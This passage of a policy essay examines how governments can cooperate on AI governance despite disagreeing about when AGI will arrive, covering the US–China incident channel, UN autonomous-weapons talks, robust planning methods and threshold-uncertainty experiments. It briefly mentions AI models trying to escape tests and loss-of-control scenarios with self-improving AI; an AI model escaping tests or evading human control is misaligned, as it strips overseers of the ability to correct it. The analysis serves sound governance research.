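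An incident-reporting channel like this would be as useful if AGI arrived in 2045 as in 2027, provided that small incidents come before large ones and somebody recognises them. How early the warnings come depends on the threshold for reporting, which the governments have not specified. If they report only proven harm, they will get much less warning than if they also report a model that tried to escape a test and failed.

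### What followed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that it was their third meeting of the year. The accounts of what they decided about AI don't match.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It doesn't describe any agreement on AI or mention the dialogue or the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed to set up "minimum guardrails", but doesn't explain what these are. Trump apparently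 said that they had discussed superintelligence without defining it, so it isn't clear whether they were talking about AI in general or about machines far smarter than people.

Bessent gave a third account on American television the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview, he described the agreement as a rule that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. These commitments are quite different, since a drone that chose its own target in an ongoing battle would break the first but probably not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

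A rule that keeps humans in charge appeals to governments that disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, because it applies equally to today's drones and to later systems. But it assumes that people will have time to decide. If an officer has only four seconds to approve a strike by a future system, the officer will be involved in the decision without really making it.

The presidents' public positions were also far apart. On the day of the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had said in September that dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance". Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

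It isn't clear what happened to the exchange both governments promised for November. They had not announced a separate date for it by the 17th, and neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's reported remarks mention it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

In Wu (2026), *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, some experts defend the September results as more useful than they look, because working groups can stop problems from escalating. That seems right, but Sarah Kreps of Cornell University explains the limit in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026): while both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, both have also told the world how much AI matters for competition. Both also have too few agencies that can test models and follow up. Without them, Asia Society writes, an endorsement from the top "produces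 a channel rather than a process".

### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human, give some idea of how long binding rules might take. States agreed to take up the subject in 2013, under a treaty that restricts particularly harmful conventional weapons. By 2019 they had agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, they decided to start drafting rules. Experts have two years to write them, and governments haven't settled whether the rules will be legally binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

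If the experts meet their deadline, the text will have taken 15 years. A process of the same length that began now would finish in late 2041. Toby Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, so on his forecast the process would more likely than not finish too late. The LEAP experts expect transformative AI later, and on their forecast it would probably finish in time. A treaty this slow could therefore still be useful, but it relies on transformative AI taking a long time to arrive.

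The 15 years also reflect reluctance as much as difficulty. The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block the rest, and both the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. States that wanted an agreement could move much faster. But any serious limit on frontier AI would also need American consent and affect military advantage. A treaty on AI development would therefore probably take longer than the Council of Europe's convention, which avoided the problem by leaving defence out.

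### The answers compared

| Effort | Assumption about timing | Event that changes duties | Revision | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | No date; cites rapid change | None | At each summit, now about yearly | 5 months |
| International AI Safety Report | No date; several speeds considered | None | Yearly, with interim updates | 6 months to interim version, 14 to full report |
| Network of testing institutes | No date; dangers show up in tests | None | As members agree | 6 months to first meeting |
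| UN panel and Global Dialogue | No date; yearly findings are fast enough | None | Yearly | About 17 months to a panel with members |
| Council of Europe convention | No date; harms can be assessed and remedied | A party identifies a risk | By amendment | 5 years to signature |
| G7 code and OECD reports | No date; voluntary yearly reports are enough | None | Reports yearly, code as needed | About 18 months to first reports |
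| China's proposed organisation | None stated | None in the original proposal | Not specified in the original proposal | Proposed in July 2025 |
| US–China dialogue and channel | No date; incidents give warning | An "incident", which neither side has defined | No published schedule | 4 months to first talks |
| UN autonomous weapons talks | No date | None yet | No rules yet to revise | 13 years to start drafting |

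None of the efforts specifies an arrival date, and only two include an event that could change what a government is supposed to do. The time it took to set them up was roughly proportional to how much they require. A meeting took five months to arrange, and the only treaty took five years to write.

### If AGI arrived in March 2028

These efforts could lack dates because their designers planned for every timeline, or because the efforts require so little that the timeline doesn't matter. One way to tell is to imagine that in March 2028 an American company discovers it has built AGI.

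The summit declarations wouldn't require any government to respond. Bengio's team could publish an update, and the UN panel could discuss the system in its next summary. The institutes could test the system if the company let them. The company might describe its precautions in its next report to the OECD. If the Council of Europe's convention were in force, its parties would have to assess the risks to their citizens' rights, but could set aside anything they considered a matter of national security. Washington might call Beijing if it decided that a discovery counted as an incident even though no accident had happened.

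All of these responses would be the same in March 2048. A government that did nothing would break no promise, except perhaps under the convention. So the second explanation is better for most of these efforts. A duty can come too early or too late only if it burdens someone, and these efforts mostly take up the time of officials and scientists.

The Council of Europe's convention is the main exception. Its drafters had to write real obligations without knowing what AI would become, so they tied the obligations to risk and left the details to each party. The convention is the best evidence here that a binding text need not assume when transformative AI will arrive, but it isn't strong evidence, because this flexibility made the convention easy to satisfy as well as durable.

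Light duties can still be useful. A government that wants a stronger agreement in a crisis will save time if the people who would run it already know one another. The US–China talks got going in four months partly because the trade teams were already meeting. But yearly meetings may also let leaders appear to be dealing with AI when they aren't. This depends on whether staff prepare between meetings, which outsiders can't easily tell.

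### Which could take on more

The incident channel would be the easiest to strengthen. The two governments could agree on a definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting it and a named office on each side, and none of this would slow either country's AI industry. They could then rehearse with a hypothetical incident. They would still need domestic rules to make sure their own companies told them about incidents quickly. Other countries would also want to know about accidents that affect them, so a version open to more members would be better, though harder to agree on.

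The testing institutes could do more if governments gave them the authority. They already employ the kind of people needed to judge whether a model has become dangerous, but they depend on companies for access, and China is outside the network. The dialogue may be a way around China's absence. Siddiqui and colleagues compared more than 40 Chinese and American documents to find common ground, and recommended that official talks cover tests for dangerous capabilities. Bessent has since included pre-release checks on advanced models in the agenda he expects for the American side, although China's published summary doesn't mention them.

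G7 governments could pass domestic laws making the OECD reports compulsory, without a new treaty. Regulators could then check reports that are now voluntary. The laws wouldn't reach Chinese companies, and yearly reports would still be too slow for emergencies.

Parties to the Council of Europe's convention can already add stronger duties by amending it. But amendments need broad agreement, and the exemption for national security would probably remain after any amendment. The convention seems more useful for addressing the ordinary harms of AI, such as discrimination or surveillance, than for limiting what companies may build.

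The scientific bodies should probably stay as they are. If a panel could trigger a rule, governments that dislike the rule would have a reason to fight over the panel's membership. The American vote against the UN panel suggests that this can happen even when a panel has no power. The scientific bodies can still help a stronger agreement by giving governments a common account of the evidence. For that purpose, it matters more that Chinese and American officials both trust the report's authors than which organisation publishes it.

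## What can states agree on without agreeing about timing?

Most existing efforts avoid arguments about timing by requiring little of anyone. A more demanding agreement could also avoid these arguments if governments supported the same measures for different reasons. For example, a government that expects AGI in 2029 might want incident reports because a small accident could be its last warning, while one that expects AGI in 2050 might want them because AI agents already break into other people's computers.

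### Agreeing on what to do but not why

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how people in a legal dispute can agree on an outcome, and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. When an abstract question divides them, they move to a more specific one. For example, two judges might both allow a protest march, one because free speech helps voters govern themselves and the other because people have a right to express their beliefs.

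*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) describes two kinds of incompletely theorized agreement. People can agree on an abstract phrase, such as "freedom of speech", and leave its meaning for later. Or they can agree on a particular practice without agreeing on the principle behind it. Countries use the first kind of agreement to write a constitution and the second to live under it.

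The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is mostly an agreement of the abstract kind. The United Nations adopted it in 1948 with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions, although its supporters disagreed sharply about where rights come from. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled hearing, at a UNESCO meeting, that people with opposed ideologies agreed about the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

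AI policy is similarly divided between people who worry mostly about current harms, such as biased algorithms, and people who worry mostly about AGI. Both groups can support limits on military AI, measures against AI-generated disinformation, and more caution about publishing research that others could misuse. Campaigners from both groups have already worked together on autonomous weapons.

An agreement like this makes most sense when people can't settle their disagreement soon and face an urgent practical problem. Disagreement about timing clearly meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because the urgency of AI policy depends partly on when AGI will arrive. A government that expects AGI in 2050 will mainly feel urgency about problems AI already causes, so the case for a joint measure has to include those problems.

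### Consensus or truce

John Rawls called a related idea an "overlapping consensus". Citizens with different religions and philosophies accept the same principles of justice, each for moral reasons that come from their own beliefs. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, which either side would abandon if that side became strong enough. An overlapping consensus requires shared principles, so it is more demanding than Sunstein's agreements, in which judges may share nothing beyond their decision in one case.

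In the RAND report *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people can enjoy the benefits of AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives and rival powers remain stable enough to make that possible. Yuan (2026), introducing Fudan University's Chinese translation, highlights the report's claim that both the United States and China would benefit from preventing futures in which they could no longer decide their own course.

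It's encouraging that researchers in both countries find this principle appealing. But it doesn't tell either government whether to admit inspectors, and a deal between them might last only until one decided it was far enough ahead to leave, which with AI could happen within months. The safest measures to start with are probably those that each side would want to keep even if it were ahead.

### When the disagreement comes back

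The main objection to incompletely theorized agreements is that an unresolved disagreement returns as soon as somebody has to interpret the text. This happened with human rights. Governments took until 1966 to turn the Universal Declaration into binding law, and they had to split it into two treaties, the first on civil and political rights and the second on economic, social and cultural rights. The United States has ratified only the first, and China only the second.

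A treaty that required "proportionate safeguards against imminent loss of control" would have the same problem. A government that expects AGI in 2029 would think the duty applied now, while one that expects it in 2050 would think it didn't apply for a couple of decades. The governments would have given up the chance to argue about their forecasts without getting a usable rule.

Sunstein's advice to be more specific is a good reply. Suppose the treaty instead required governments to report, within 72 hours, any case in which an AI agent entered a computer system without permission. Both governments would interpret this requirement in much the same way.

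But specific rules become outdated faster, and no rule covers everything. Judges can resolve a new disagreement in the next case, but states often have no court that both sides accept. Before the first dispute, states would need to choose who interprets the rules. They would also need to meet regularly to update them.

Unlike disagreement about the source of human rights, disagreement about timing is also something that events will eventually settle. By 2035 everyone will know whether AGI arrived by 2030. A government that signed mainly out of fear may lose interest if it didn't, or will want much more than the agreement provides if AI is accelerating. A durable agreement therefore needs measures that a government would still want after learning that its forecast was wrong.

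### Planning for many futures

Analysts have a method for finding such measures. They use it under deep uncertainty, when people don't know the probabilities of different futures or can't agree on them. Mengesha (2026), in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, argues that plans based on contested forecasts tend to end in gridlock, because people can't agree on the assumptions, or in overconfidence, because the plan fails when the future turns out differently. The alternative has four steps:

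1. Describe many futures that differ in important ways, such as how soon AGI arrives and how much warning there is.
2. Test every measure in every future.
3. Keep the measures that do acceptably well in most of them, and study where they fail.
4. Agree on signs that would show which future is arriving, and revisit the plan when they appear.

Governments more often rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues criticise this approach in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026). Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for people without symptoms spreading a disease, as happened with COVID-19. Britain's national assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, so a ministry that expected AGI in 2035 couldn't include it.

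The table below applies the method to three measures and three futures. The scores are invented and run from 0 (useless or harmful) to 10 (excellent).

| Measure | AGI by 2030 | AGI around 2040 | AGI after 2055 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limits on development now | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Shared testing and incident reports now | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Research only, for now | 0 | 4 | 8 |

Suppose one government gives these futures probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Strict limits then score 7.6 on average, shared testing 5.4 and research 1.6. If another government gives them probabilities of 5%, 25% and 70%, the averages are 1.25, 5.5 and 6.6, in the same order. Each government's favourite is the other's last choice. But if they keep only measures that score at least 5 in every future, they are left with shared testing, which is worth about the same to both.

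States still have to agree on the scores and that 5 is good enough. If a score of 5 in the first future means people probably lose control of AI, no measure in the table is acceptable in all three futures.

### A pilot with 28 crises

Mengesha and colleagues tried a version of this method in the summer of 2026. They collected 28 crisis scenarios in four groups: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only familiar or likely crises, they wrote three yes-or-no questions for each group and looked for scenarios matching every combination of answers. One question for loss of control was whether AI had already begun to improve itself.

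They also listed 65 actions a government might need to take in a crisis, such as cutting off an AI system's access to compute. For each pairing of a crisis and an action, a rater decides whether the crisis calls for the action, whether a competent government could take it without preparation, and whether anything could replace it. The rater then scores how well the action would work and how much it would harm others.

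The team compared several rules for setting priorities, including favouring anything that would help without doing much harm, counting only actions that would change the outcome decisively, and considering only threats to human survival. International joint action and getting the government's own institutions to act ranked near the top under most of the rules. If this result holds up, a government could start preparing for joint action before deciding how much risk it is willing to take.

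The results differed under the rule that counted only decisive actions. Restricting AI systems already in use met that rule in 32% of scenarios, more than any other action, while mobilising institutions met it in just 4%. So the actions that help in the most crises may not be the ones that most often stop them.

This is weak evidence. Mengesha and colleagues did the ratings themselves, covered only 13 of the 65 actions, rated each at most twice, and call the numbers illustrative. They also rated what a government would want to be able to do, but other governments may refuse joint action even if it would be useful in almost every crisis.

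The pilot also involves some forecasting. The team gave no scenario a probability, but it counted them all equally, so the results depend partly on which scenarios it chose. Half of the combinations for loss of control involve AI that has already improved itself, and most of the 28 scenarios fit rapid progress better than slow progress. Someone who expected slow progress would probably have written a different set.

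### Twenty policies for Europe

*AI Preparedness*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, uses five possible futures: progress levels off, a few companies dominate, the United States and China enter an arms race, countries cooperate after a serious incident or strong evidence of danger, or a takeoff occurs in which AI fully automates its own research.

CFG's evaluators rated more than forty policies for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the five futures, and kept the twenty that did best. Several would support international coordination. For example, Europe could develop verification technology and offer it to rival powers as a neutral broker, or set up a joint research institution like CERN.

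But CFG classes both as long-term projects. Of the six policies it considers most urgent, only investment in safety research is in its global governance group. The other five would mainly strengthen Europe itself, through easier access to capital, more computing capacity, AI experts in government, better cyber defence and models that are harder to misuse.

A policy can therefore be robust for one government without helping governments to agree. More data centres might leave Europe better off in all five futures, but if every region built more for the same reason, they would all have more invested in the race and more to lose from slowing down. An agreement needs measures that are robust for all its parties, so each party should test the measures itself. CFG's ratings, like those in the crisis pilot, also come from its own evaluators, and other governments might score the policies quite differently.

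### Opponents who agreed on policy

People with opposed forecasts about AI have agreed on policy. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI that rapidly surpasses humans. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor from the same month, argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That November, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with three of the scenario's writers and the researcher Nicholas Carlini.

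Their forecasts are very far apart. For "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can do but faster and cheaper, Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Thomas Larsen's 2033 and Eli Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Yet all of them supported these policies:

- fund research on alignment, but don't rely on it as the only defence
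- keep current AI from controlling critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, without human oversight
- require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, and have independent auditors test their models
- protect whistleblowers and independent safety researchers
- build enough expertise in government to follow what AI companies are doing
- encourage the spread of useful AI through the economy
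- watch for rapid AI progress that a company is keeping secret

The agreement between *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor does not extend to much more capable systems. *AI 2027* holds that solving alignment is essential for strong AGI because other controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in those other controls. The two sides also disagree about whether AI that improves itself would become superintelligent or be held up by a lack of real-world data. None of the policies on their shared list would limit how capable a company may make its AI.

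They also shared some predictions, which may not last as long as the policies. They thought that AI in early 2029 would still be unable to discover new science independently, but AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 already makes that doubtful. Nothing on the list depends on that prediction, since an audit, for example, is useful whether or not the model can do original research.

The six researchers could agree much more easily than two governments could, because none of them had to worry that another would secretly train a more powerful model. The article is therefore decent evidence that disagreement about timing isn't what keeps governments from agreeing on audits and reporting. Rivalry and cost are probably bigger obstacles, and an agreement without dates would remove neither.

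### Which measures depend on timing

Some international measures depend much more on timing than others. The table compares six of them in two scenarios, with AGI arriving in 2028 or in 2045.

| Measure | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2045 | Dependence on timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Useful if it starts soon | Useful for ordinary accidents too | Low |
| Crisis channels | Useful if staff know what to do | Useful if staff keep practising | Low |
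| Shared testing | Useful if testers get access quickly | Useful if tests keep up with AI | Low to moderate |
| Verification research | Mostly unfinished | Probably ready | Moderate |
| Model security | Extreme measures may be worth the cost | Extreme measures may cost more than they save | Low for basic security, high for extreme |
| Limits on development | Possibly decisive, if enforceable | Probably premature if they start now | High |

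Incident reporting and crisis channels, like the one Washington and Beijing agreed on in September, require few resources and deal with problems that already exist. Shared testing requires more, but Sarma and colleagues consider the ability to evaluate AI a worthwhile investment no matter when AGI arrives.

Verification research is less certain to be ready in time. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would intercept data passing between AI chips, and sensors that would measure a data centre's power use to check whether it matched the work the operator had declared. They found a plausible way around every obstacle they identified, but many of these devices have not been built or properly tested. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly concludes that controls on AI hardware are feasible in principle but unevenly developed.

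Some of the work on verification has to happen in sequence, so extra money after a crisis wouldn't speed it up much. Scher and Thiergart therefore want to start early, especially on the parts that take longest. They add that working verification could make an agreement more likely, which is a reason to start before any government has promised to accept limits.

A government that expects AGI in 2045 might still want verification for commercial reasons. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, partly because it can't check what buyers do with them. Baker and colleagues point out that if it could check, it might allow more sales and block only dangerous uses. Chip companies would earn more and foreign buyers would get chips they can't buy now, whatever happens with AGI.

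States can judge a measure by how much they would lose if it proved mistaken, as well as by whether it would work. If AGI arrives before verification research is finished, governments lose a research budget. If they limit development two decades too early, they could lose many of AI's benefits. Sarma and colleagues recommend that security policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon. They acknowledge that this reasoning, taken to extremes, can justify almost any precaution. The argument is much more persuasive for a testing institute than for a ban.

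### Are these measures enough?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had advocated several measures that he considered useful on any timeline, including independent testing and better security at AI companies. In March 2025 he began to doubt that they would be enough. In *What if the timelines are correct?* (2025), he concluded that the measures would almost certainly fall short if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027.

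Clark's examples of stronger measures have downsides if AGI turns out to be far away. Extreme security could make AI company employees miserable and slow their work until the companies dropped the measures. Compulsory testing before release would add friction and could provoke a backlash, as a proposed California law did in 2024. Loud public warnings about a specific misuse could give somebody the idea, or make people ignore later warnings if the misuse never happened.

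The other evidence mostly supports Clark's worry. In the crisis pilot, some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 rated actions at once, with no substitute for any of them. A government that had prepared half of them might be no better off than one that had prepared none. CFG also warns that the necessary capacity would have to exist before a takeoff, because nobody could build it during one.

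How much this matters depends on the chance of early AGI. With the scores from the earlier example, strict limits beat shared testing if the chance of AGI by 2030 is above 47%, assuming the remaining probability is divided equally between the two later futures. The threshold falls to 31% if shared testing would be useless against AGI that arrives that soon, and so scores 0. Toby Ord gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance within five years, which would put him below both thresholds, while some heads of AI companies would be above them.

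So the forecasts matter again once governments consider stronger measures. But the example overstates the value of strict limits, because a score of 10 assumes that governments could enforce them immediately. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of cheating, and the limits might not last long enough to help. Compulsory testing likewise needs people who know how to test. Even a government sure that AGI would arrive by 2030 would want to start on testing and verification, though it would want to finish much faster.

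Governments could also prepare strong measures now and use them only if a specified danger appears, as in an if-then commitment. A government can act alone too. If it expects AGI in 2028, it could impose extreme security and compulsory testing on its own companies, accepting that this burden may prove unnecessary if its forecast is wrong. This wouldn't stop thieves from stealing a model from a less careful country, but it would protect models developed at home.

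Limits on development are much harder to adopt alone, because a country that slows down by itself gains only about as much time as its lead over other countries. Limits are therefore the measure for which governments that expect transformative AI soon most need other countries' consent, but governments that expect it later have the least reason to accept them.

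## Do states cooperate when nobody knows where the danger begins?

Governments that want to limit AI development may not know how far AI can advance before it becomes dangerous. Climate negotiators have a similar problem. Warming could make the polar ice sheets collapse, but nobody knows exactly how much warming it would take. Experiments based on the climate problem suggest that people cooperate well when they know where the danger begins and badly when they don't.

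### The poker-chip experiment

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played for real money in groups of ten, and the instructions didn't mention the climate. Each player had ten cheap chips worth €0.10 each and ten expensive chips worth €1 each. Players could contribute chips to a joint project or keep their value in cash. Each contributed chip paid every group member €0.05. If the group's total fell below a threshold, every member suffered a large loss. Each player also had a separate €20, so nobody could lose money overall.

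The cheap chips stand for ordinary cuts in emissions and the expensive ones for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Ten players have only 100 cheap chips between them, so a group that wants to be safe has to buy some expensive ones too. Ten groups played each of four versions:

| Threshold | Loss per player | Average group contribution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 chips | €15 | 150.9 chips | 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss |
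| 150 chips | €10 to €20 | 155.5 chips | 10 of 10 groups avoided the loss |
| 100 to 200 chips | €15 | 77.2 chips | Loss certain for 9 groups, 93% likely for 1 |
| 100 to 200 chips | €10 to €20 | 79.9 chips | Loss certain for 7 groups, 80% to 91% likely for 3 |

When players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe, and also knowing how bad the catastrophe would be made no significant difference. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, catastrophe was certain for 16 of 20 groups and at least 80% likely for the other four. Those four also suffered catastrophe after a computerised spinning wheel picked the actual threshold.

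The players could communicate only by proposing a target for the group and pledging a personal contribution before they contributed, and neither was binding. With a known threshold, 98% of players contributed at least as much as they had pledged. Two groups failed, each because one member broke a pledge. With an unknown threshold, players proposed higher targets but contributed about half as much, and more than three-quarters of them fell short of their pledges. Many said afterwards that they had used their proposals to get others to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, in which countries agreed to limit warming to 2°C and then pledged cuts too small to achieve it.

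### What one more chip is worth

If everyone knows that the threshold is 150, the obvious plan is for each of the ten players to contribute 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive. Each player then keeps €5 and receives 150 × €0.05 = €7.50, for a total of €12.50. A player who contributes nothing while the other nine follow the plan saves €6, but the group's total drops to 135 and everyone loses €15. That player ends up with €11 + €6.75 − €15 = €2.75. Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each player wants to cooperate as long as the others do.

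An unknown threshold changes the value of a chip. Between 100 and 200 chips, each additional chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That saves its buyer an expected €0.15 (a hundredth of €15), on top of the usual €0.05. The buyer of an expensive chip therefore pays €1 and gets back €0.20. But each of the ten members gets €0.20, so the group gains €2 from a chip that costs €1. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, because whatever the others do, each player does better by holding back.

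The group does best if everyone contributes all 20 chips, which guarantees safety and leaves each player with €10. On average, a player who instead keeps the ten expensive chips gets €18, and the other nine lose €2 each. If everyone does this, the group contributes only 100 chips and has no chance of safety. Then even the cheap chips aren't worth contributing, because each costs a player €0.10 and returns €0.05 to that player. If every player follows self-interest, the group contributes nothing and each player loses €4.

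The students were more generous than this. Over a third of those who faced an unknown threshold contributed exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply. But even if everyone in a group did this, the total would be only 100, the bottom of the range. About 30% of players contributed nothing.

### The width of the range

In theory, groups should be able to cooperate if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 15.8 chips, and fail if it is wider. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, one more chip within that range is worth 15/*w* + 0.05 euros to its buyer. This covers the €1 price only if *w* is no more than 15/0.95.

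Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, report results for 500 students and five ranges, all centred on 150:

| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Decisive at the threshold | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
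| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results for the known threshold and the widest range are identical to those from 2012, so they may come from the same games rather than a repeat. The three ranges in between are more informative. With a range of 10 chips, four groups made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30% chance of safety. With a range of 20 chips, every group suffered the loss. Cooperation broke down between ranges of 10 and 20 chips, as the theory predicts.

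In another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, people cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced none (cited in Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*). Telling governments that a point of no return exists might therefore encourage some restraint even if scientists can't say where it is.

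### Warnings during the game

The players' uncertainty stayed the same throughout these experiments, but real governments might learn more as they get closer to the danger. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, who played in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player began with $40 and could contribute up to $4 a round. If the group missed the threshold, its members lost 90% of what they had left.

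Some groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range by either 70% or 90%.

| Information about the threshold | Average group contribution | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
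| Narrowed by 70%, to $84–$156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed by 90%, to $108–$132 | $124 | 61% |

The more precise warning raised contributions to about the level of the groups that had known the threshold all along, while the less precise one had no significant effect. With the more precise warning, the chance of avoiding disaster rose from 42% to 61%, which is still far below 90%. The rise wasn't statistically significant, perhaps because there were only ten groups of each kind. Contributing $22 per player would have guaranteed safety after this warning, but most groups aimed for about $20, which left them with an even chance of disaster. Only two of the ten reached the safe total.

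Uncertainty did less damage here than in the poker-chip game, where groups facing the widest range had almost no chance of safety. The games differ in several ways, so the reason isn't clear. Players in a game with ten rounds can see whether others are contributing and respond, which may explain the difference. Governments also deal with one another repeatedly, so the poker-chip results may understate how well they would cooperate.

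A warning could also reveal that the danger is closer than anyone thought. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, 750 adults, each with 40 tokens, played online in groups of five. Some groups began with a threshold range of 50 to 150 tokens. Halfway through, they learned that the range was actually 135 to 165, or 145 to 155, which raised the expected threshold from 100 to 150.

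These groups contributed much more after the warning, but usually not enough. Only 28% of those with the less precise warning and 36% of those with the more precise one reached 150 tokens. Neither rate was significantly higher than the 28% among groups that had faced a range from 100 to 200 since the start. The late start probably made 150 harder to reach. A group that had contributed 60 tokens by halfway needed 90 more and could contribute at most 100 in the remaining rounds.

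Even groups that knew the threshold sometimes failed to reach it when doing so took most of what they owned. Every group that knew from the start that the threshold was 100 reached it, but only 64% did when they knew it was 150, which took three-quarters of everything the group owned. If avoiding an AI catastrophe required governments to give up most of the benefits of advanced AI, they might fail to do it even if they knew exactly where the danger began.

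### An unknown date and an unknown danger point

Not knowing when AI will become dangerous is different from not knowing which capability would make it dangerous. Suppose two rival states advance AI in steps, and both know that step 60 would cause a catastrophe that harms them both. Neither wants to take that step, so they can agree to stop at step 59 even if one expects to get there in 2029 and the other in 2050.

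Now suppose the two states know exactly when they will reach each step, but the dangerous one could be any of the next 100. Each step then adds one percentage point to the risk, an expected loss of one unit for each state. A state that gains 1.5 units from a step will want to take it even though the combined expected loss is 2 units, and knowing the dates doesn't change that.

Removing dates from an agreement lets governments with different forecasts sign the same text. It doesn't show them where the danger begins, and AI seems closer to the case where that point is unknown. Even Scher and colleagues, who propose a cap on compute, concede that nobody knows how much compute would be dangerous.

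Governments could draw a line themselves, for instance by agreeing on a capability threshold. This would at least make clear what each state had promised. But a state that crossed the line by one step would still add only one percentage point to the risk and gain 1.5 units. The students could also have drawn their own line at 200 chips, and about a third of those with an unknown threshold proposed doing so. The proposals had little effect because nothing happened to players who ignored them.

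The two kinds of uncertainty are also related. A government that expects AGI in 2050 probably thinks today's systems are well short of the danger point, while one that expects AGI in 2029 may think the next model could cross it. They would disagree about whether the next step carries any risk, even under a treaty that never mentions a year.

### How far the analogy goes

The experiments are much simpler than diplomacy. Students who stand to lose €15 may behave differently from ministers responsible for a country, who also have to answer to voters, companies and armies. It is reassuring that the results were consistent across students in Germany, a university community in Australia and adults online, but nobody has run such experiments with stakes anywhere near those of AI.

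The players were also equals, whereas a few companies in the United States and China build the most capable AI. That concentration could make cooperation easier. With ten players, a buyer got only a tenth of a chip's benefit to the group. With two states, each bears half of the shared harm from an AI step, so they disagree only about steps worth between one and two units to the state that takes them. But a state that cheats can do far more harm than a student who keeps a few chips.

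The size of the loss also matters. In the poker-chip game, a range of 100 chips prevented cooperation because a hundredth of €15 was too little to justify buying an expensive chip. If the loss had been at least €95, buying each expensive chip would have been worthwhile for the player, provided the rest of the group was contributing too. A government that thinks AI could end civilisation might therefore restrain its AI development out of self-interest, even if it is very unsure where the danger begins.

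But governments disagree about how bad the outcome could be, and the experiment is only weak evidence that this disagreement is harmless. The students who played didn't know whether they would lose €10 or €20, but even €10 was worth avoiding. None of them was in the position of a government that thinks advanced AI carries no serious risk.

### A prize as well as a danger

The largest difference between these experiments and an AI race is how much a player can gain by not cooperating. A student who kept chips gained a few euros at most, while a state that gets to superintelligence first might gain a lasting advantage over its rivals. Several models of AI races include this advantage, and their results differ on whether fear of disaster is enough to stop a race.

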